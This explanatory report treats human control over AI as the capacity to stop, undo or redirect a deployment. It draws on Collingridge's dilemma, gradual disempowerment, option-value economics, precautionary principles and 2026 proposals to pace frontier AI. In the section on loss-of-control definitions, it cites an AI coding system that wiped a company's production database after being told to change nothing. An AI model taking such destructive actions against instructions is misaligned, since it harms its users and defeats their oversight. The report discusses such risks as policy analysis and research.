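# Preserving the capacity to reverse course as the core of human control over AI

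## What does it mean to define human control over AI as the capacity to reverse course?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is an aim of AI safety research and, increasingly, of law, but people use the phrase for different things. An engineer may mean that a system follows its instructions. A regulator may mean that a named person approves each important decision. In a third sense, a society controls AI as long as its members could, together, still stop an AI deployment, undo its effects or change its direction. This ability is the society's *reversal capacity*. On this view, a society that uses AI for nearly everything can still be in control of it, but may have lost control if nobody could get by without its AI systems any more, even if those systems do exactly what their users ask.

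To illustrate the definition, suppose a national health service hands the reading of its scans to an AI system. In the first year, radiologists check every result. By the fifth, they check one in twenty. By the tenth, most have retired or moved to other work, and the service has stopped training new ones.

Stopping means ending further use of the system by switching it off. Undoing means restoring what the system changed, which here would involve re-reading old scans, tracing the patients whose tumours the system missed and rebuilding the staff. Redirecting means choosing a different path from the present position. For example, the service might keep the AI for sorting urgent cases and let doctors make the final decisions again.

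A society can have one of these abilities and lack the others. The health minister may be able to switch the system off within the hour but have no way to help a patient whose cancer it missed two years ago. Even the ability to switch it off may be of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could bring about civilisational collapse, points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but "lack an acceptable way to continue essential services afterward".

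Even in ordinary software, stopping an action is different from undoing it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents (programs that act on their own through other software) can call into five classes of reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi argue that permission to use a tool does not determine whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. In their experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on whether someone had captured the earlier state and on what had changed since. The classes are open to dispute: an AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the original ones. A health service's earlier state is much harder to capture than a file's, since much of it is what radiologists know how to do.

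### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people could change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

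Collingridge's example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how manufacturers built cars and how drivers used them, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems caused by lead in petrol. Decades later people knew the harms, but change had become very hard because so many other technologies had grown up around the car. Economists study a related pattern called path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later ones more expensive or more likely than others.

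Collingridge thought it hopeless to escape the dilemma by forecasting better, as most attempts try to do. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that any decision may turn out to be wrong. He also separated decisions under risk, where people can attach probabilities to the outcomes, from decisions under ignorance, where they cannot even list the outcomes. Choices about new technologies are decisions under ignorance, so he worked on the other half of the dilemma, which is how to make mistakes easy to correct. He called a decision "highly corrigible" when people would discover a mistake in it quickly and at little expense, and when the mistake would do only minor harm that they could undo quickly and at little expense. (AI researchers now apply "corrigible" to systems that accept correction or shutdown, rather than to decisions.) He considered the rule of choosing highly corrigible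 decisions equivalent to two others: choose systems that are easy to control, and "keep your future options open".

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, discuss Collingridge's notion of control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose little by abandoning them. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, and distrusted long lead times and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seems to justify the planners' decision. Something similar could happen in the health service. If AI makes reading a scan almost free, doctors will order more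 scans, and soon no human workforce could read them all.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy's main objection builds on this. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to take the most corrigible path gives a planner no basis for calculation. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so counting options is pointless. People want more *desirable* options, and identifying those takes some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Croy also argues that a less flexible route may be justified if the mistakes are trivial or the goal is urgent enough, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He settles for a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives a society develops should be corrigible.

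This objection is strong against a planner who must choose among untried technologies, but it seems weaker where the fallback is an arrangement that people used until recently. The health service does not need to foresee the harms of AI to know what reading scans without it involves, because it did that for decades and has the payroll records. It cannot know whether the fallback will ever be worth its cost. Genus and Stirling raise a different difficulty that applies in both cases. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in correcting it, but he never explained how to determine who they are.

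### Gradual disempowerment

In Collingridge's dilemma, a government can still try to change course, though it finds doing so slow and expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a society might end up with no one in a position to try. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. It requires no revolt by machines, and each replacement may make sense to those who carry it out.

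Their argument begins with why these systems serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that the systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even rulers who care little for their subjects have to keep them fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. When AI can do the work, this need disappears. Deliberate action then weakens too, because a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers.

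Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss "effectively irreversible" because people would need the help of the other systems to repair any one of them, and they would be losing control of those too. Suppose that AI takes most wages and citizens ask the state to share out the profits. That protects their incomes, but the state no longer depends on their taxes while they depend on its payments, which gives the state leverage over them. Competition makes this harder to reverse, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge at some cost may lose ground to one that does not. Past tyrannies still needed human soldiers and clerks, who could refuse orders, and a state with automated security forces would lack that check. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people who wanted to return would no longer have the means, even though a return would be physically possible.

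This argument is based on incentives and supported by historical parallels such as oil states, which can listen less to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Nobody has measured the process, and Kulveit and colleagues list where its tipping points lie among the open research questions. They believe that people can still intervene now, but say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is a weak point, because if progress stalled while people still did half of all jobs, firms and states would still need them.

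The mechanism can operate on a small scale even if the global scenario is wrong. If the health service replaces its radiologists, it loses the people who are most likely to notice that the system has begun to miss tumours and who would have to take the work back.

### Reversibility in definitions of loss of control

Official documents on AI risk already contain a version of this idea in their definitions of "loss of control", but they differ on whether a loss of control must be hard to reverse to qualify as one.

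The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Under the new wording, a society that could switch its systems off only at ruinous cost has lost control, whereas the old wording left this case unclear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its entire emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, keeps the "no clear path" wording. It counts cases in which people passively cede control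 as loss of control, and cites gradual disempowerment as one way this could happen.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not require that control be hard to regain. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as a loss of control under the Code, but not under the 2025 International AI Safety Report, because the users regained control easily. The Code's wording covers stopping and redirecting a model fairly well, but not repairing what the model has already done.

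Stix and colleagues propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. The scale runs from events that people can contain fairly easily, through events they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to permanent ones such as human extinction. The researchers drew 40 scenarios from 130 works, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

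Treating persistence as a separate axis is an advance for anyone who cares about reversal, but Stix and colleagues do not yet measure it separately. They used economic damage as a proxy for both axes and entered the same estimate on each, so their 12 points cannot show an event that is mild but lasting. A health service's slow loss of its radiologists is such an event, because it does little harm on any given day but is hard to reverse. They also set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain. Their definition of persistence covers only interrupting an event, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up.

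In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) go further and make irreversibility the whole subject of AI safety. They start from the fact that if each of *N* independent actions has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million and a million actions, that is about 63 per cent. They conclude that AI should have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, no direct control of critical resources and no freedom to expand its own powers. This rule would keep an AI away from weapons but would do nothing for the health service, where a second doctor could correct any single reading but the combined effect of ten years of readings is irreversible.

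### Why the idea appeals to people who disagree

For a single person, control may mean getting what she wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines it similarly, as the ability to "set and get goals". A society has the additional problem that its members want different things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement over how AI systems should behave fundamentally unsolvable, and mentions voting as one way institutions settle such matters acceptably.

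Preserving the capacity to reverse course requires less agreement than settling on a shared goal. One citizen may be convinced that AI readings will save lives, and another that a patient deserves a human doctor. Even if neither can persuade the other, both could vote for a law requiring the health service to remain able to go back to human doctors, the first because she may be wrong about the error rates and the second because he hopes to win the next vote. Similarly, the losing side in an election accepts the result partly because there will be another election.

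It is less clear how far the agreement would extend. It covers the power to change course but not the cost of keeping that power, and the first citizen may tire of paying radiologists to read scans that a machine has already read. It also leaves open who holds the power. Collingridge, in Genus and Stirling's account, wanted rival interest groups to share decisions, each with a veto, but a group could use its veto to block a reversal as easily as a deployment.

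### The health service after ten years

The invented health service is now in its tenth year of using AI, and a study suggests that the system misses a rare cancer more often than radiologists used to. Should the service have kept some radiologists reading scans all along, even though the expense would have looked like waste every year until now? Perhaps it should have waited before starting, given that some of the patients whose cancers were missed have died. It can end the contract and re-read the archive, but it is unclear whether doctors who last read a mammogram eight years ago can still do it well, or whether hospitals could cope with the queues now that every clinic expects results within minutes. Other countries have tried to withdraw from large technologies, including nuclear power, and the minister might learn from their experience what to expect.

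There may also have been a point of no return, after which nobody was willing or able to do what reversal required. It might have been the year the last experienced teacher of radiology retired, and quite possibly nobody noticed. If reversal is still possible, someone has to have the legal power to order it, whether that is the minister, the medical regulator or the company that owns the system. Someone also has to decide how many missed cancers would justify reversal, and whether to set that number before the results are known.

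The patients may not want a human alternative to the AI system. Most like quick answers, and many have never had a scan that a person read. If they don't want it, those who insist on keeping it are spending public money on their own view of medicine, when others would spend it on nurses. And if the system mostly does what the patients want, some will ask why they need to be able to go back in order to be in control.

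## Why pay for an option to reverse that may never be used?

When the health service pays radiologists to read scans that a machine has already read, it keeps open the option of returning to human readers, which it hopes never to need. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until people know more *option value*. An option can have this value even if nobody ever uses it, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns.

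The American economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the idea in 1964, with a national park as his example. People who may never visit the park would still pay something to keep the option. The owner cannot charge people who never visit, so he may close a park that is worth keeping. Weisbrod thought this mattered most where reopening would be very expensive or impossible. A hospital that keeps its radiologists is in a similar position if other hospitals would call on them in an emergency. It bears the whole cost and cannot bill anyone for the reassurance.

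In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, found another reason to keep options open, which holds even for a planner who does not mind risk. They considered irreversible projects such as building on wild land. A planner who compares average benefits with average costs decides as if she could not wait. If she will know more next year, she can use that knowledge only if she has left the land alone. Arrow and Fisher called the extra worth of leaving it alone *quasi-option value*. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain payoffs with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often.

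Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). According to Li's summary in *Metis AI* (2026), it covers any commitment that is irreversible, has an uncertain outcome and can be made now or later. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to build it later with better information. It should count that loss as a cost of building, so the project must do more than cover its other costs.

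### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to deploy an AI system across a public service. Deploying it now yields an immediate benefit of £4 billion. The system then has a 0.6 probability of turning out well and bringing another £10 billion. Otherwise, it turns out badly and costs £12 billion.

If nobody can undo the deployment, its expected value is 4 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 5.2. A planner who asks only whether this is positive will go ahead.

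If she can wait until she knows which case she is in, she gives up the early 4 and deploys only if the news is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is 0.8 more than deploying now, even though deploying now was worth doing. If she waited and learned nothing, she would have to decide on the averages, and waiting would be worth only 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. The quasi-option value is the difference, 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, which equals the expected loss she avoids by learning which case she is in.

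Finally, suppose she can undo the deployment at a loss of *c*, which is below 12. She collects the early 4, and in the bad case she loses *c* instead of 12. Deploying is then worth 10 − 0.4*c*, which is more than waiting is worth whenever *c* is below 10. If *c* is 5, deploying is worth 8. A society that can reverse a deployment at a small loss therefore has less reason to delay, because it can take the early benefits and still act on what it learns.

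By the same calculation, with *c* at 5, keeping reversal possible is worth 2 to the planner, since her best alternative is to wait and get 6. If the bad case had a probability of only 0.1, irreversible deployment would be worth 11.8 and reversible deployment 12.5. The option would then be worth 0.7, even though there would be a 90% chance that she never used it.

Li goes too far in concluding from this literature that maximising expected value is the wrong method for irreversible acts, since every figure above is an expected value. The mistake is to calculate expected value as if a sequence of decisions were a single one. Including the later decision also shows why uncertainty favours waiting. If the good case yields 20 and the bad case loses 27, the average is unchanged and irreversible deployment is still worth 5.2, but waiting is now worth 12.

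The example overstates the benefit of reversal by assuming that undoing the deployment prevents the whole loss of 12. In the health service, some patients would die before anyone noticed the missed tumours. If 3 of the 12 is lost before then, *c* must be below 7 for deployment to beat waiting.

### When people learn only by deploying

The case for waiting depends on information arriving while the planner waits. If she can find out how the system turns out only by using it, waiting is worth 1.2, because she learns nothing in the meantime. Deploying is worth 5.2 even if she can never undo it, so with the same payoffs it is now the better choice.

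Even when information will arrive whatever the planner does, Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of it can either lower or raise the size of her first commitment, depending on the shape of the payoffs. In the example, it raises the commitment if the chance of a good outcome is 0.3 and the reversal cost is 5. A planner who will never learn anything should not deploy, since deploying would be worth −1.4 if she kept the system and −1 if she later removed it. A planner who will learn the truth next year should deploy now, because she can undo it if the news is bad. That plan is worth 3.5, against 3 for waiting.

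This is the main point of disagreement between the two best-known economic models of AI adoption.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might not be able to withdraw language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

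In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology when its gain today from doing so exceeds μ × λ × η × *L*. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the sector cannot go back. *L* is the sector's total future loss from being stuck, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Because these terms multiply, halving η justifies as much adoption at a given moment as halving μ. If every sector could always go back, η would be zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better.

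Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Acemoglu and Lensman work through a case in which the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the adopting sectors cannot return to the old technology. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters little when the gains keep growing, so faster progress calls for slower adoption. Where the damage is small compared with a sector's output, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

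In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, but he does not conclude that this was too fast. He assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises with use, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model harm comes to light over time whether or not anyone uses AI, a process Gans calls "lab learning". Laboratory tests of an AI tutor's answers, for example, cannot show how students and teachers will change their habits once every school has one.

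Suppose that in his two-period model full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 3, and the second period counts for 90 per cent of the first. A planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt if the chance of harm is below one third. If she can learn by doing and can reverse, she should adopt fully at any chance below 49 per cent. When the chance is above one third, she accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmful.

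If she cannot reverse, learning pulls her towards the middle. At a 25 per cent chance of harm she would have adopted everywhere, but now she should go only 78 per cent of the way, so as to be stuck with less if the news is bad. At 35 per cent she would have adopted nothing, but now she should go 46 per cent of the way in order to find out. (These figures follow from the payoffs that Gans defines. Some formulas in his January 2024 manuscript contain slips in the algebra, which do not change the direction of his results.)

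| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI widely | Adopt faster | Slower if the planner was inclined to adopt; faster if she was mildly against it |
| In the laboratory, with time | No change | Slower if she was inclined to adopt; no change if she was against it |

The effects in the table are relative to a planner who expects to learn nothing. Gans seems right about harms that depend on how a whole population behaves. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the gap and list learning through early adoption as a question for future work.

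Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat the dispute as a question of how many users it takes to learn about a system's harm. A developer may release its system to a limited group, and the chance of learning about the harm rises with the size of the group until it reaches certainty. They propose that a regulator choose first between full release and a trial, then, after a trial, between general release and withdrawal. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm does not, because developers are more optimistic than society about the risks and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of such a trial.

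The scheme works if the harm shows up in a small group and the regulator can still withdraw the system from that group. If the harm would show up only across the whole population, a trial large enough to detect it would be a full deployment. A trial in three hospitals might reveal the missed tumours, but it would not show what happens to radiology as a profession when students stop choosing it.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies similar reasoning to a single firm. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, finds that faster AI progress can justify delaying full deployment if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. A pilot beats waiting only when what the firm learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. The case for deploying early is stronger if the firm can replace the underlying AI model without rebuilding everything around it.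 In this report's terms, such a firm has lowered the cost of redirecting.

### Without a planner, a probability or a price

In the worked example, one planner makes the choice, bears all the consequences, and knows the probabilities and the reversal cost. Governments deciding about AI usually have none of these advantages.

Competing AI companies make many of the decisions. Waiting was worth 6 because the gains would still be there a year later. If a rival would take half of them, waiting is worth 3, and a company should deploy even if it can never reverse. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models this problem. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm in the model prefers to stop only if its rivals stop too. If firms cannot properly observe whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), research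 effort rises steeply with the number of competitors. With the model's settings chosen so that three racing laboratories put half their effort into research, two would put in 11 per cent, and four or five would reach the model's upper limit of 95 per cent.

Even without a race, private users would do too little to preserve the option to reverse. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) contains a model in which AI assistance erodes people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Users value that ability less than society does, so they adopt more AI than would be best overall. Moderate use can benefit everyone, but beyond a threshold the ability collapses. As with Weisbrod's park, no one can charge everyone who benefits from keeping the option.

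Small disagreements about probability can change whether the advice is to wait or deploy. In the worked example, waiting is better than irreversible deployment only if the chance of a good outcome is below two thirds, so an official who puts it at 60 per cent should wait and a colleague who puts it at 70 per cent should deploy. Real disagreements are much larger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100.

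Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that limits the damage in the worst case, assuming that the technology is irreversible and that the firm knows more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks. They propose a hard limit on development or deployment. The firm is free below the limit, and the regulator moves it as its own information changes. A limit is necessary because some learning can be worse than none. Each month without a disaster may make the firm just confident enough to continue when the regulator would have stopped, had it known what the firm knew.

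A low reversal cost also reduces the need to estimate probabilities. In the worked example, if *c* is below 4, deploying yields more than waiting whether the system turns out well (14 against 10) or badly (4 − *c* against 0), so the planner does not need to know how likely each case is. This gives some support to Collingridge's preference for corrigible decisions when people cannot list the possible outcomes, but the argument requires an upper limit on the reversal cost and on any harm done before anyone notices.

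Nobody knows how much people would learn by waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines proposals to slow AI development that would both cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and limit the total delay. In Gan's main scenario, safety research must cut the danger from the final system by a factor of 57. Even if a laboratory used all its computing power for safety, this would take about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits. His inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

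The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a less cautious conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the interests of people already alive, who will eventually die even without AI. According to Mindplex's summary, *Bostrom on AI development*, a long delay is justified only when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress makes the delay unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless.

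The cost of reversal may be the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A minister who approves a deployment on the promise that undoing it would cost 3 expects the deployment to be worth 8.8. If undoing it would actually cost 11, the deployment was worth 5.6 and she should have waited. The supplier has an incentive to promise the lower figure. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the chance that a sector is stuck is a fixed number, which they set at one half for illustration, and Gans treats adoption as either wholly reversible or wholly irreversible. In practice, reversal tends to cost more as use spreads, which is a problem if wide use is also the only way to discover the harm. The health service could estimate the cost by switching the system off in one region for a month each year and having doctors read every scan. It would have to count the cost of that month as part of the option's price.

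## Does the risk of irreversible harm justify holding AI back?

When officials cannot reliably quantify a danger, they can fall back on a rule of caution, which lawyers call a precautionary principle. The best-known one comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Governments agreed that when the environment is threatened with "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

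The Rio wording is weaker than people often assume. A government may not use unsettled science as an excuse for doing nothing, but it may still reject a measure because it costs too much. For example, it could not refuse outside testing of AI models merely because researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control, but it could refuse if the testing was not worth the cost. Some later versions go further. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists and activists called for whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof.

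### Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) complains that "irreversible" remains poorly defined, and he distinguishes two meanings people give it.

The first is lost flexibility, and it leads to what Sunstein calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Suppose a regulator faces a possible irreversible loss and does not know how likely it is, how large it would be or when it would come. Taking a precaution now lets her act on what she learns later, so she should be willing to pay up to the precaution's option value. If the loss then turns out to be minor, she lets the option lapse. He calls this extra spending an "irreversibility premium".

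He sums up the attitude as "act, then learn". The phrase can mislead in a debate about AI, because by "act" he means taking precautions, such as cutting emissions before anyone is sure of the damage. A government that lets companies deploy an AI system everywhere while it waits for evidence of harm follows the opposite rule, "wait and learn".

Sunstein's second conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. When a species dies out, neither money nor another species can really replace it. He does not conclude that a species is infinitely valuable, and he says that this conception does not imply any particular policy. It implies only that people should not treat the extinction as an ordinary loss.

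The health service that hands its scans to AI could suffer both kinds of loss. If its last radiologists retire, it loses flexibility, and how much that matters depends on what it later learns about the system. The death of a patient whose tumour was missed is a unique loss, and nothing the service learns afterwards will help the patient. Paying to keep options open is a good response to the first kind of loss but does little about the second, which the service can only prevent. Human extinction would be a loss of both kinds.

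### Four objections to precaution

Sunstein himself raises the objection that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back, and if a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody will have had the oil in those years. He replies that, under his two conceptions of irreversibility, Jones's afternoon calls for no special caution because it leaves his later choices much as they were and destroys nothing unique. This reply works for tennis, but many changes that AI brings fall between trivial losses and clearly irreversible ones, and a regulator would still have to say how much later choice people must lose before the rule applies.

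Another objection, from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that strict precaution forbids everything. A rule against any step that might cause irreversible harm would stop the health service from using AI, which will miss some tumours, but also from continuing to rely on radiologists, who miss some too.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He borrowed John Rawls's conditions for when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must have good reason to distrust any probability estimate, they must care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options must include outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the rule against every disaster they can imagine.

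Gardiner's rule does not cover the health service, which can measure how often its system misses tumours. Superintelligence is a better candidate, because experts disagree enormously about the probability of disaster and extinction is unacceptable. The condition about gains is doubtful. Someone who finds life without superintelligence good enough can accept that condition. Bostrom, who argues for accepting large risks, rejects it because he counts the death of everyone now alive among the losses from staying safe.

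Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answered the charge of paralysis differently in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Suppose a plausible, unproven route to catastrophe is enough to justify halting AI training. Then a plausible, unproven route from the halt to a different catastrophe, such as a dictatorship gaining a decisive lead, is enough to rule the halt out. Officials must then demand better evidence of both or look for a precaution that the same standard doesn't rule out. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the cheaper ones. This removes the paralysis, but people will still disagree about which catastrophes are plausible.

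The third objection is that regulation is hard to reverse too. Robert Pindyck, whose work with Dixit on investment appeared in the previous section, pointed out in 2000 that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs filters cannot get the money back if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some pollution stays in the air for centuries and cannot be removed if it proves harmful, which is a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of each irreversible loss.

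For AI, the comparison depends on the kind of rule. A temporary restriction can be easy to lift. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access (Fortune, 2026). A licensing system is harder to remove, because the agency that runs it and the firms it licenses to do the testing will both want to keep it.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has made the broader case against precaution in technology, first in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) and later about AI. He argues that if governments plan around the worst cases, people will never get the best ones. He would let developers go ahead by default and rely on courts, recalls and existing law to correct mistakes. He has also warned that any global authority strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe would itself be dangerous. His remedies suit harms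 that someone can repair or compensate, which include most of what could go wrong with a scan-reading system, but they are of little use against a harm that leaves nobody to sue. His warning about a global authority is harder to answer, because a powerful regulator may be very difficult to get rid of.

The fourth objection is that a delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. A four-month delay would then lead to about 20 million deaths, or a quarter of one per cent of the people now alive. On average, the delay would still save more of the people now alive than that if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A four-year delay would have to lower it by about 3 points. A short delay therefore needs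 only a small gain in safety to save lives overall, but whether it brings that gain depends on what people do with the time.

### The letter and the Amodei plan

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the automated development of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. The signatories gave competition as the reason, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)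 similarly described an industry in which no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

By September some laboratory leaders wanted more than tools. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law.

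The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of a model whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block its training as well as its release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. If a model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

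The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

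Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so China would have to slow down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

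Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If the model is right, the United States would lose between a third and two thirds of that lead by adopting the 60-day wait alone. Without an agreement, Lifland's delay of many years would use up all of it. By Steel's test, then, the argument about authoritarian states counts much more heavily against a long pause by one country than against Amodei's wait.

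### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already answered the September essay by arguing that product liability should discipline AI companies and that they did not need an approval regime.

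Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse. But he doubts that Amodei should have much say in the remedy, since Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

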